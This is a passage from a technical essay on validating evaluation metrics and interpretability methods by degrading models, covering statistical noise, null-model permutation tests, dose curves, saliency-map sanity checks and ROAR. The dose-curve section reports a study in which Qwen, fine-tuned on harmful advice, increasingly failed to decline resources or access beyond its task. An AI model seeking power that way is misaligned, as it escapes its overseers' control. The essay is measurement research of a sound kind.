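Scores also vary with the wording of the prompt, the choice of judge and the temperature (how randomly the model picks its words). *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows that this variation does not shrink as the number of test questions grows. Adding a thousand questions makes the score more precise for one judge and one wording, but does not show what the score would be with a different judge or wording.

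*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which arises because a model answers the same question differently each time, from data noise, which arises because a different set of questions would give a different score. A tester can easily remove much of the data noise by giving the intact and degraded models the same questions and comparing their results question by question. This can reveal differences several times smaller than an unpaired comparison would.

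Kaplan's study used such pairs and also checked that the whole procedure found no difference when there was none. Each of 40 model set-ups answered every question twice, and Kaplan compared the two sets of answers as if they came from different models. On questions about self-interest, the 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. The judge caused only 2% to 16% of the variability. Most of the rest came from the models' own randomness, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better judge.

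### When the score does not change

An unchanged score may mean that the metric is insensitive or that the test was too small. A true change equal to the smallest reliable difference would go undetected half the time, because noise is as likely to push the measured change below that threshold as above it.

A test has an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the threshold plus 0.84 for the margin above it). The standard error is the standard deviation of the estimated difference. With Kaplan's 30 self-interest questions, each in six wordings, the smallest detectable change was about 3 percentage points for a model that gave the safe answer about 95% of the time. It was about 6.5 to 11 points for models that gave the safe answer less often and whose answers varied more. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions.

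To show that two scores are the same, a tester has to choose the smallest change that would matter and then check that the data rule out anything larger. Finding no significant difference is not enough, even in a large test. Kaplan's earlier paper, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (2026), set this margin at 0.3 points on a rating scale and called two versions of a model equivalent only if the 90% confidence interval for their difference lay entirely within 0.3 points of zero.

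The fine-tuning study has examples of both outcomes. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned step by step before answering, the copy trained on 75% harmful advice scored within 3 points of the copy trained on none, so a large change was unlikely. With reasoning off, the copy trained on 25% harmful advice scored 4.7 points lower than the copy trained on none, but the uncertainty was too great to rule out either no change or a change of more than 5 points. A tester with a result like that needs more test questions before concluding that the metric is at fault.

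### Testing against null models

Reseeding can show that two scores differ by more than luck. It cannot show that the intact model scores higher than a model without the property would. For that, the tester needs a null distribution, which is the spread of scores that null models get. The appendix to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets out a test:

1. Choose a family of null models, such as networks of the same design with freshly drawn random weights.
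2. Choose a test statistic, T, that is higher when the explanation fits better. For a probe, this could be its accuracy. For a saliency map, it could be the correlation between the importance the map gives each part of the input and the effect of altering that part.
3. Run the whole method on the intact model and record its score, T_obs.
4. Draw B null models and run the whole method on each, including any training of probes.
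5. Count the null models that score at least as well as the intact one and calculate

p = (1 + number of nulls with T ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If the intact model is another draw from the same family as the B null models, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all B + 1 scores, so its chance of coming first is 1/(B + 1). The 1 in the numerator counts the intact model itself.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that leaving out the extra 1s produces too many false alarms. With 20 nulls and a 5% threshold, the uncorrected fraction gives a false alarm 2 times in 21, or 9.5% of the time. It can also give a p-value of exactly zero. If geneticists test 30,000 genes with 1,000 random shuffles each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of zero even when no gene has any effect. No correction for multiple tests can remove these false alarms, because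 zero multiplied by any number is still zero.

The test is valid for any number of nulls, but the number limits how small p can be. With 19 nulls, the smallest possible value is 0.05, and with 99 it is 0.01. Testing many layers or components requires more nulls. For example, the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so testing 12 layers at an overall level of 5% requires p ≤ 0.05/12, which takes at least 239 nulls. Each null must also be a separate network. Nineteen probes trained on one random network show how much the probe's training varies, but they count as only one null.

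### Significance and size

The p-value doesn't measure how far the intact model scores above the random networks. Suppose a probe scores 0.87 on an intact model, and probes of the same kind, trained on 19 networks with random weights, score 0.85 at best. None of the random networks scores as high as the intact model, so p = (1 + 0)/(19 + 1) = 0.05, although the gap is only 0.02. If the best random network had scored 0.51, the gap would have been 0.36 and the p-value would still have been 0.05.

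The p-value depends only on the intact model's place in the ranking, so it is the same in these cases. The same problem arose with real data in *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026), which compared ways of training AI agents using eight pairs of runs for each comparison. In four comparisons, all eight differences favoured the same method, so p was 2/256, or about 0.008, whatever the size of the differences.

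The tester should therefore also report the gap in the metric's own units. Suppose that guessing would score 0.50 in the invented example and that the 19 nulls average 0.84. The intact model scores 0.37 above guessing but only 0.03 above the average null, so training accounts for about 8% of the probe's apparent gain over guessing. Testers commonly divide the gap by the standard deviation of the nulls, but this can make a small gap look large when the nulls score much alike. If their standard deviation is 0.005, the gap of 0.03 becomes six standard deviations.

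Testers can check whether a statistic behaves as intended by first trying it on simulated scores. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* simulated its main statistics before measuring any model, once with no effect and once with a planted effect of known size. The test should produce false positives no more often than its threshold allows and should detect the planted effect. One simulation showed that a simple comparison would have reported an effect where there was none, so the paper used a different baseline.

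### The dose curve

A series of doses shows how the score changes as the damage grows. The usual summary is Spearman's rank correlation, which correlates the ranks of the doses with the ranks of the scores. A result of −1 means that every larger dose gave a lower score, and 0 means that the score had no overall tendency to rise or fall as the dose increased.

Take another invented example, a safety score that should fall as the damage grows:

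| Dose | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety score | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The damaged model gets a better safety score than the intact one at doses 1 and 2, even though the rank correlation of −0.90 looks like strong support for the metric. These doses matter most in practice because the damage users meet, such as quantization, is usually mild. If the score had risen and fallen over equal numbers of doses, the correlation could have been close to zero, as it would be for a score that does not respond to damage at all.

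To catch reversals in the expected order of scores, the tester should plot every dose and compare each one with its neighbour and with the intact model. A reversal counts against the metric only if it is larger than the smallest reliable difference and recurs in other damaged copies. Averages can hide reversals. *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning* (2026) tested a measure that should separate clean from corrupted training data more easily as the corruption grows. Pooled over 12 tasks, the measure's success rose from 0.556 to 0.676 to 0.706, but four of the tasks did not follow this order.

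Rank correlation also ignores the size of the change. A score that falls from 0.900 to 0.899 to 0.898 as damage increases has a perfect rank correlation of −1 with damage. The slope measures this size as the change in score per unit of damage. Testers should calculate it from the damage they achieved, not the damage they intended. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) calculated slopes this way because its tools for corrupting grading checklists did not always corrupt exactly the share requested. For weight noise, the achieved damage is again the lost accuracy, not σ.

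A single slope describes the data well only if the relationship is roughly linear, which it isn't always. Kaplan measured how often Qwen declined to gain more resources or access than its task needed. The table shows the change in this rate, in percentage points, from the copy trained on no harmful advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
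| Reasoning on | 0 | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Reasoning off | 0 | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |

The rank correlation is nearly the same with reasoning on (−0.99) and off (−1.00), but with reasoning on, the score hardly changes until harmful answers make up more than three quarters of the training data. A tester who stopped at 75% would have concluded that the score was insensitive, and one who tried only 0% and 100% would have missed the flat stretch. The models' medical advice also stayed almost entirely harmless over the same range, so the flat stretch does not mean that the questions were faulty. The questions measured how the model behaved with reasoning on, which was a poor guide to how much training had changed it.

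Kaplan's zero dose was a copy fine-tuned on correct advice, not the original model. That fine-tuning did not make the model's behaviour worse, but it moved the power-seeking reading from Qwen's activations about twice as far as the harmful content moved it beyond that point. A comparison with the original model would have made all of that movement look like harm.

### The Geometric Canary experiment

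*The Geometric Canary* (Raju, 2026) gives an unusually detailed dose curve. Raju used 26 embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that similar sentences get similar lists, and injected random noise at 51 levels, with σ from 0 to 0.5. At each level, Raju measured how well a simple classifier could still tell favourable from hostile film reviews, and how far the arrangement of the sentences had drifted from the original.

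Three metrics measured the drift. Shesha, Raju's own, ranks the distances between pairs of sentences and checks how far the ranking has changed. CKA compares the overall pattern of similarities and gives most weight to the strongest patterns. Procrustes rotates the noisy arrangement to fit the original as closely as possible and measures what still does not fit. The averages over the 26 models include these:

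| Noise, σ | Accuracy lost | Shesha | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 0.012 | 0.009 | 0.076 |
| 0.10 | 0.4% | 0.054 | 0.039 | 0.154 |
| 0.20 | 2.8% | 0.208 | 0.171 | 0.315 |
| 0.30 | 9.4% | 0.488 | 0.411 | 0.484 |
| 0.40 | 16.9% | 0.705 | 0.657 | 0.631 |
| 0.50 | 22.5% | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.716 |

The rank correlation with lost accuracy was 0.927 for Shesha, 0.937 for CKA and 0.935 for Procrustes. All three metrics pass a basic degradation test, because they rise as noise damages the models and start rising before accuracy falls noticeably.

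The correlations are less impressive than they look because adding noise increases both drift and accuracy loss. Ranking by noise level alone, without measuring the models, would put the average losses in almost the right order. A harder test would be whether, among models with the same noise level, those that drifted furthest also lost the most accuracy.

The correlations also don't help in choosing between the metrics, because they are almost equal even though the metrics have very different false alarm rates. Among mildly altered models that had lost less than 1% of their accuracy, Procrustes raised a false alarm in roughly 40% of cases and Shesha in about 7%.

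The noise experiment also doesn't show that drift is bad, because Shesha detects change whether or not the change is damage. Raju compared 23 language models before and after developers trained them to follow instructions, which is meant to make them more useful. Shesha averaged 0.251, about the same as in a similar set of language models after noise with σ between 0.15 and 0.20. The noise experiment didn't measure any safety property either, so it gives no direct evidence about refusal or honesty. *Litmus* (2026) argues that sensitivity to broken outputs and agreement with real quality are complementary, and that a metric needs both.

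A curve reported as monotonic still needs checking at each dose. In another of Raju's experiments, the damage came from adding small weight matrices of increasing rank, a measure of their complexity. The paper describes drift as rising monotonically with rank, but its Shesha scores fall from 0.047 at rank 4 to 0.029 at rank 8 before rising again. Despite this dip, the rank correlation across all seven matrix ranks is 0.96. CKA and Procrustes dip at the same point, so the cause was probably the particular matrices and not a fault in one metric. Testing several damaged copies at each rank would have settled the cause.

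### What to report

Testers make many choices, and they can easily settle on the ones that give the result they hoped for. *Hidden Measurement Error* cites work by Baumann and colleagues, who found that someone determined to mislead could reverse 68% of statistically significant effects just by choosing a suitable model and prompt. Testers can limit this risk by deciding what counts as a pass before they run the test. *ChartGenEval* (2026), which tests scores for AI-generated levels in rhythm games, required each score to fall as the dose rose, to be lower at the strongest dose than in a matched control, and to stay level under changes that should not matter.

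Predictions can also include the size of the expected change. Kaplan's earlier paper registered expected losses of 0.59 and 1.05 rating points for two degraded versions of a model. Both versions lost points, in the predicted order, but the losses were about twice as large as expected. A prediction of direction alone would not have revealed this difference.

A report of a degradation test should contain:

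- The prediction as it stood before the test, including the claim at stake, the expected direction and size of the change, the smallest change that would matter, and the results that would count as a failure.
- Every dose, both intended and achieved, with the model's general accuracy at each and a description of the zero-dose control.
- The number of metric runs for each copy, the number of separately damaged copies at each dose, the seeds, and the smallest reliable difference that follows from them.
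- The family of null models and what it preserves, the number of nulls, their average, spread and best score, and the p-value, with a correction if there were several tests.
- The effect size at every dose, in the metric's own units and with a confidence interval, alongside the gap between the intact model and the nulls. If the score did not change, the report should give the largest change that the data cannot rule out.

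## Saliency maps: tests with random weights and random labels

In a 2018 study, Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from trained networks with maps from degraded ones to test how much of each map came from what the network had learned. At the time, researchers often chose between saliency methods by looking at the maps, and a map that traced the outline of a bird in a photo seemed better than a map of scattered dots. But the outline is in the photo itself, so a map can trace it even if the network has learned nothing about birds.

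### How the methods work

Most of the methods start with the gradient, which is how much the network's score for a class would change if a given pixel became slightly brighter. These methods differ in how they use the gradient.

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Displays the gradient at each pixel |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value |
| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient over a series of images that brighten from black to the real image, then multiplies by the pixel's value |
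| SmoothGrad | Averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image |
| Guided Backprop | Works out the gradient backwards through the network but discards negative values at every ReLU |
| GradCAM | Uses the network's last convolutional layer to make a coarse map of the regions that raise the score |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backprop map |

A ReLU passes on positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Guided Backprop discards negative values at the ReLUs, which produces much cleaner pictures than the plain gradient. The method became popular for this reason, but the cleaner pictures are not evidence that it is accurate.

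### The 2018 experiments

The study's main network was Inception v3, which sorts ImageNet photos into 1,000 classes. Adebayo and colleagues randomized its weights cumulatively in 17 steps and compared the saliency map at each step with the original map. They also randomized each block of layers on its own. Random weights drawn from normal and uniform distributions gave the same results.

They ran the same tests on smaller networks for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. They also used these networks for the label test, comparing maps from networks trained on permuted labels with maps from networks trained on true labels.

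They measured the similarity of two maps in four ways:

- Rank correlation without signs ranks the pixels by the strength of their values, treating −3 and 3 as equal.
- Rank correlation with signs ranks them from the most negative to the most positive.
- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares the brightness and pattern of the two maps patch by patch.
- The HOG measure (histogram of oriented gradients) records the directions of the edges in each block of 16 × 16 pixels and correlates the records of the two maps.

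They used SSIM and HOG only for ImageNet, since both suit natural photos. To find the baseline score for no similarity, they also compared the gradient maps of 50 photos against pure noise. All four measures were within 0.002 of zero.

### Which maps changed

The gradient and GradCAM passed because their maps changed as the weights became random. Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM failed. The Guided Backprop map stayed almost the same while the upper layers, which turn visual features into a decision about the class, became random. Guided GradCAM has the same fault because it multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backprop map.

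In an early version of the paper, Adebayo and colleagues described Guided Backprop as completely unaffected by randomization, but they later corrected this. Randomizing the lower layers does distort the map, although the map from a fully random network still looks a lot like the input image.

In a medical example, the researchers took a network that estimates a child's age from an X-ray of the bones and made two Guided Backprop maps, one with the network's trained weights and one with entirely random weights. They could hardly tell the maps apart. A doctor who used such a map to check which bones the network relied on would have learned very little about the network, though the map would still have shown something about the X-ray.

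### Why integrated gradients looked intact

Integrated gradients was harder to classify. After randomization its maps still showed the object clearly, but the signs of the pixels, which indicate whether each one counts for or against the class, were scrambled. A model with two pixels shows how both can happen:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the first pixel is bright (x₁ = 10), the second is dark (x₂ = 0.1), and training has produced the weights 2 and −1. The gradient map is the two weights. The gradient is the same at every brightness, so each pixel's value in the integrated gradients map is its weight times its brightness. (The 2018 paper has an extra factor of one half, which would not change the pixels' relative values.) Randomizing the weights might then change them to −1 and 2.

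| | Trained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2, −1 | −1, 2 |
| Integrated gradients | 20, −0.1 | −10, 0.2 |

In the gradient map, the second pixel has replaced the first as the strongest. In the integrated gradients map, the first pixel is still the strongest because it is a hundred times brighter, but it now counts against the class instead of for it. If that map showed only the strength of each pixel, it would look much the same before and after.

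The bright pixel would dominate with almost any random weights. If both weights come from the same normal distribution around zero, the dark pixel can dominate only if its weight is more than 100 times as large in magnitude as the bright pixel's, which has a probability of (2/π) × arctan(1/100), or about 0.6%. The bright pixel's sign flips half the time.

Integrated gradients can pass or fail depending on whether the similarity measure takes account of the signs of the attributions. Binder and colleagues cite a reply by Sundararajan and Taly, two of the method's inventors, who found that integrated gradients passes cumulative randomization when the test keeps the signs.

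Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, confirmed that multiplying by pixel values causes the problem. They computed integrated gradients on an Inception network with and without this multiplication. During cumulative randomization, SSIM was only about half as high without it, and the maps soon looked random. Rank correlation fell to about zero in both cases as soon as they randomized the last layer.

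The multiplication did little harm in text. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also randomized BERT, a language model they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews, and both versions of integrated gradients changed immediately. Each word enters the model as a long list of numbers, so they added up the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancelled, which removed the pattern that the input had contributed. A method that fails the randomization test on photos may therefore pass it on text.

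### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks where brightness changes sharply in an image. It uses no network or training data, so its output can't reflect anything about a network. Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like this output. People tend to accept such a map as an explanation because it highlights the object's edges, which they expect the network to use.

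The study also explained why a network that has learned nothing can draw edges. Take a network with a single filter of 3 × 3 random weights. The filter slides over the image, a ReLU follows at each position, and the network adds up the results. Each pixel affects nine positions of the filter, so its gradient is the sum of the filter weights for those of the nine positions where the ReLU is on:

gradient at a pixel = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a₉w₉

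Each a is 1 if the ReLU at that position is on and 0 if it is off. In a plain area such as a clear sky, all nine positions get the same input, so they are all on or all off, and every pixel in the area gets the same gradient. Near an edge, some are on and some are off, and the gradient differs from the gradient around it, so the outline appears in the map whatever the nine weights are.

Deep networks stack many such filters, and the researchers suggested only that a similar principle might apply to them. Even so, the example shows that a recognisable outline is not evidence that a network has learned anything.

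### Noise gets the best score

If noise has a similarity of zero to everything, even a method that produced fresh noise every time, without using the network, would get the best possible result in the randomization test.

Binder and colleagues proved this for SSIM. The part of SSIM that compares the patterns of two patches, A and B, is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the patches, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Two unrelated patches have a covariance of zero. With variances of 0.04 each and the usual C of 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1, the result is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. The proof shows that, as long as the two maps are not negatively related, no method can get a lower average than one with zero covariance. The same holds for rank correlation, and for the squared difference between maps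 after scaling.

Noise may also help real saliency methods pass the randomization test. In deep networks with ReLUs, gradients change so erratically from one input to the next that they behave much like noise. The plain gradient's good result could therefore reflect its sensitivity to the weights, its noisiness, or both, and the similarity score cannot distinguish between these explanations. A tester can get some idea by comparing two maps from the same trained network, one for the original image and one for a slightly altered copy. If those two maps already differ greatly, a difference after randomization is little evidence that the method is sensitive to the weights.

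Binder and colleagues then used 1,000 ImageNet photos to compare how methods ranked in the randomization test and in an occlusion test. The occlusion test takes the 30 patches a map marks as most important, replaces them one after another with blurred copies, and measures how much the network's score for the class falls. Guided Backprop clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, although it had done much worse than all three in the randomization test. Several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of each layer in turn until it reaches the pixels, also beat these three methods in the occlusion test.

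Occlusion is an imperfect test because a photo with 30 blurred patches is unlike anything the network saw in training, but it at least uses the trained network that people want explained.

Besides noise, Binder and colleagues gave one other explanation for the disagreement, which is that trained lower layers preserve part of an accurate map. They calculated how strong this effect is. Suppose a layer has two groups of units of equal size, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any unit in the other. If the active group raises the output once the weights above are randomized, the chance that the less active group raises it more is at most 1/2 − arctan(10)/π, or about 3%. The arithmetic is the same as for the bright and dark pixels, but here the persistence is real because the active units still drive the output.

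They concluded that the test can show only whether randomization affects the map at all, and that nobody should use it to rank methods that pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly calls both the weight test and the label test necessary but not sufficient.

*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposed a fix called competition for pixels, which compares the maps for all possible classes and removes the less relevant pixels from each. Such a fix may well improve a map, but when a method is designed with the test in mind, passing the test is not enough to show that the maps are better.

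### Different measures, different verdicts

Even with full randomization, which leaves no trained lower layers, the test result can depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) tested an image classifier that produces its own saliency maps. The maps appeared to clearly fail when compared by cosine similarity, which was 0.963 between the maps from before and after full randomization. However, the top tenth of image areas in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, and the maps' rankings of the areas were negatively correlated.

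The high cosine is less strange than it looks. Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction, and lists of positive numbers always do to some extent. For two unrelated maps with average μ and standard deviation s, it is about

μ² / (μ² + s²)

If the values in two unrelated maps typically vary by 20% around their average, the maps' cosine similarity is about 1/1.04, or 0.96. Two smooth maps can therefore get a score like the one in *qZACH-ViT* even if they have nothing in common. Subtracting each map's average first removes this problem by turning cosine similarity into ordinary correlation.

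*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) compared its own method's maps for a trained network and a fully randomized one, using 100 ImageNet photos. The correlation was 0.278, the cosine similarity was 0.357, and the overlap between the selected regions was 0.042 as a share of their combined area. All three are low, so the map clearly depends on the weights. But the correlation is not zero, so something in the image or the network's design still shapes the map.

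*Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports the opposite result. It introduced a method called SplitLRP and randomized only the last three layers of VGG16, an image network. Rank correlation stayed at about 1.00 and the HOG measure at about 0.99. The paper cites the shortcomings of the test that Binder and colleagues found and treats it as one diagnostic among several. That is fair, because an accurate map should stay partly the same after this randomization. But a rank correlation of about 1.00 means that the map barely changed, even though the layers that choose the class had become random. Such a map may show which parts of the photo the lower layers respond to, but it is weak evidence about why the network chose one class over another.

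A tester should therefore report at least one measure that keeps the signs, one that compares only the most important pixels, and the score that unrelated maps of the same kind would get on each measure.

### The choice of task

An MNIST image contains only a digit on a blank background, so a trained network should use the digit and a random network will probably respond to it too. A perfectly accurate saliency method would then highlight the digit for both networks and fail the test. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that some of the 2018 results could have arisen this way. ImageNet has a milder form of the problem because many of its photos show one object in the middle.

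They framed the argument in terms of cause and effect. The test is meant to measure how replacing a trained network with a random one changes the map. But the task determines both what the trained network learns and which images the tester uses, so it can distort the comparison. They therefore ran the test on tasks where a trained network and a random one should use different parts of the image.

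In one task, they randomly selected half of the MNIST digits, deleted the bottom half of each, and trained a network to tell whole digits from cut ones. On whole digits, the Guided Backprop maps from this network differed clearly from those of a random network. In another task, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, then trained one network to classify the digit and another to classify the addition. Both networks reached 99% accuracy, and the maps highlighted whichever object the network was trained to classify.

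The third task used pairs of small ImageNet photos joined together. One photo in each pair came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and the other from a group that included baboons. The correct label was always the class of the photo from the espresso group, so the network had to ignore the other photo. The trained network labeled about 77% of new pairs correctly. Guided Backprop highlighted only the espresso on the trained network, but both photos on a random network.

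Both Guided Backprop and the plain gradient passed these tasks, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer one to the other based on the test. The evidence is example pictures without similarity scores, and it does not overturn the 2018 finding. A method that distinguishes an espresso from the baboon beside it may still produce nearly the same outline for a trained and a random network when the photo contains only a bird. But the tasks do refute the general claim that Guided Backprop is independent of the network. They also have the advantage that the tester knows beforehand what a correct map looks like.

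### The Smooth and Efficient versions

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to repair the test by proposing two new versions, which deal with noise in different ways.

The Smooth version reduces noise in the maps before comparing them. The tester makes N copies of the image, adds a little random noise to each, computes a map for every copy and averages the maps. The tester does this with both the trained network and the randomized one, then compares the two averages. Erratic values tend to cancel in the average, while anything the maps have in common remains. The researchers found that results stabilized at about N = 50. They also randomized the layers from the input upwards, so that no trained lower layers could pass on intact features.

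Smoothing sharply raised the SSIM scores of the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which counts against them. The scores of Guided Backprop and some forms of LRP hardly changed. So part of the gradient's advantage had come from noise, but apparently not most of it, because the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on the VGG-16 network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

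The Efficient version does not compare the maps with each other at all. It measures how complex each map is, using entropy, and calculates the relative increase after full randomization:

score = (entropy of the random network's map − entropy of the trained network's map) / entropy of the trained network's map

To get the entropy, the tester sorts the pixel values into bins and measures how evenly they are spread. Suppose the trained network's map has its pixels split evenly between two bins, and the random network's map has them split evenly among four. The entropies are then 1 bit and 2 bits, and the score is (2 − 1)/1 = 1. A method that always produces noise has the same high entropy for both networks, so its score is about zero. This closes the loophole in the original test. The new test needs only two maps per image.

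However, the Efficient version can miss changes in location, because entropy depends on how many pixels have each value but not on where those pixels are. If randomization moved the highlighted region from the bird to the sky without changing its size or strength, the score would be zero. The test also assumes that a random network should give a more complex map, which need not be true of every accurate method.

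Hedström and colleagues applied the Efficient version to ten saliency methods and a random baseline, on four combinations of network and dataset. Guided Backprop ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, reversing the 2018 order. The random baseline generally did worse than under the original test, as it should, but in some settings GradCAM, SmoothGrad or a version of LRP ranked slightly below it. No method was best in every setting. All ten methods produced maps that changed to some degree under randomization, so they all passed the yes-or-no test that Binder and colleagues recommend.

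### Removing the important pixels and retraining

Researchers can also test a saliency map by damaging the images instead of the network. If a map correctly identifies the important pixels, deleting them should make the network much less accurate. But heavy damage to an image may reduce accuracy whichever pixels are missing.

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos with a constant colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard image network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new network trained on photos altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the drop came from the photos' unfamiliar look rather than from the lost information.

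They therefore built retraining into their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Compute a saliency map for every image in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the pixels that the map ranks highest with the average colour. The researchers used five doses, from 10% to 90% of the pixels.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images.
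4. Repeat the training five times and average the results.

The lower the accuracy, the better the map was at finding the informative pixels. For comparison, Hooker and colleagues also used two rankings that don't depend on the network, a random one and one from an edge detector.

They first tried the procedure on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information. They used the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy soon fell, which wrongly suggested that the ranking was good. With retraining, accuracy correctly held steady until the 75% of features that carried no information had been removed.

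The main experiment used ImageNet and two other datasets, one of birds and one of food. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop all did worse than the random ranking on every dataset and at every dose. They were also no better than the edge detector. SmoothGrad did not help, although it takes 15 times as many maps. Two SmoothGrad variants did far better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance.

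The plain gradient passed the randomization test and Guided Backprop failed it, but the two performed similarly in ROAR. With 90% of the pixels removed, the best and worst of the three basic methods differed by no more than about 5 percentage points on each collection. Sensitivity to a network's weights evidently does not guarantee that a map finds informative pixels.

ROAR has limits that its inventors acknowledged. The retrained network is not the one that produced the maps, and it may learn to use information that the original ignored. If two pixels carry the same information, removing only one of them does not lower accuracy, so a map can correctly mark a pixel as important without scoring better for it.

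### Testing the metrics themselves

*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) revealed a more serious problem with ROAR by testing two random rankings instead of one. With the first, ROAR deleted scattered pixels, as in the original benchmark, and with the second, it deleted a single rectangle in a random position. Neither ranking contains any information about the network, so ROAR should have given them about the same score. The table shows the accuracy after retraining on CUB-200, a collection of bird photos.

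| Share of pixels removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered pixels | 75.6% | 72.7% | 71.0% | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| One rectangle | 65.9% | 43.8% | 28.2% | 17.1% | 5.3% |

Neighbouring pixels in a photo resemble each other, so a network can largely fill in scattered gaps, but it cannot reconstruct a bird's head when the whole head has been removed. ROAR therefore gives a random rectangle a very high score as a saliency map.

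Blurring a real map has a similar effect, because it clumps the highlighted pixels together. Blurring uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the network. Yet when Song and colleagues blurred maps with a standard filter, the ROAR score improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. On ROAD, a later benchmark that tries to correct other faults in ROAR, the score improved in 78 of 81. Across the unblurred methods, a simple measure of smoothness accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy.

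They also proved that, under ROAR, a map with no information about the network can score better than a perfect one. In a simple example, each image has two pixels, each randomly on or off, and the label is the value of the first pixel. The network relies on the first pixel for half of the images and on the second for the rest, and an accurate map marks the pixel it relies on. Removing the marked pixel leaves the label visible in half of the images, so a retrained network can still get 75% right. If a map instead marks the first pixel in every image, regardless of the network, removing that pixel always removes the label and accuracy falls to 50%. ROAR therefore ranks this map above the accurate one.

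Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed pixels spread more widely over the image. This casts some doubt on the two methods' success, which may come from finding more important pixels or from the shape of their maps. Comparing them with scattered random pixels cannot show which explanation is right. A fairer null would have the same shape as the map under test, such as the map for a different image, just as a random ablation has to match the chosen one in size and spread.

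Hedström and colleagues used a more general procedure, MetaQuantus, to compare the original randomization test with their two new versions. Some of them had developed it earlier for checking any metric of saliency maps. It applies the logic of a degradation test to the metric, with small disturbances as the negative control and severe ones as the positive control. The tester adds noise to the images in one set of trials and multiplies the network's weights by noise in another, then checks four things:

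| | Small disturbance | Severe disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| The metric's scores | Should stay similar | Should change |
| The ranking of saliency methods | Should stay the same | Disturbed maps should rank lower |

Each of the four checks gives a number between 0 and 1, and the metric's overall score is their average. The researchers tried 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of saliency methods. The Efficient version scored highest in nine and the Smooth version in seven, so the original test never came first. But the averages over all 16 were close, at 0.647 for Efficient, 0.624 for Smooth and 0.611 for the original. The researchers ran only three repetitions of each, and the standard deviations were often around 0.05, larger than many of the differences.

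All three versions score well below 1, and even a perfect score would show only that a metric is consistent. A metric that measured only how blurry a map is could do well on all four checks, because a small disturbance would barely change the blur and a severe one would break it up.

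## Probes and circuits: comparison with untrained networks

Researchers use probes to find out what a language model has learned. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the model's activations. A probe can do nearly as well on a network with random weights as on a trained one, because random layers preserve most of the information in the text and the probe itself learns from its training examples. Accurate part-of-speech predictions therefore may not mean that the model has learned grammar.

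### Why a probe works on an untrained network

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that a transformer (the usual design for language models) with random weights almost surely produces different activations for any two different texts, ignoring rounding. The activations therefore still contain the information in the text, in another form, and a powerful enough probe could in principle recover any property of the text from them.

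Often a weak probe is enough. Suppose an untrained network assigns each word in its vocabulary a random vector e, and a researcher averages the vectors of the n words in a film review:

h = (c₁e₁ + c₂e₂ + …) / n

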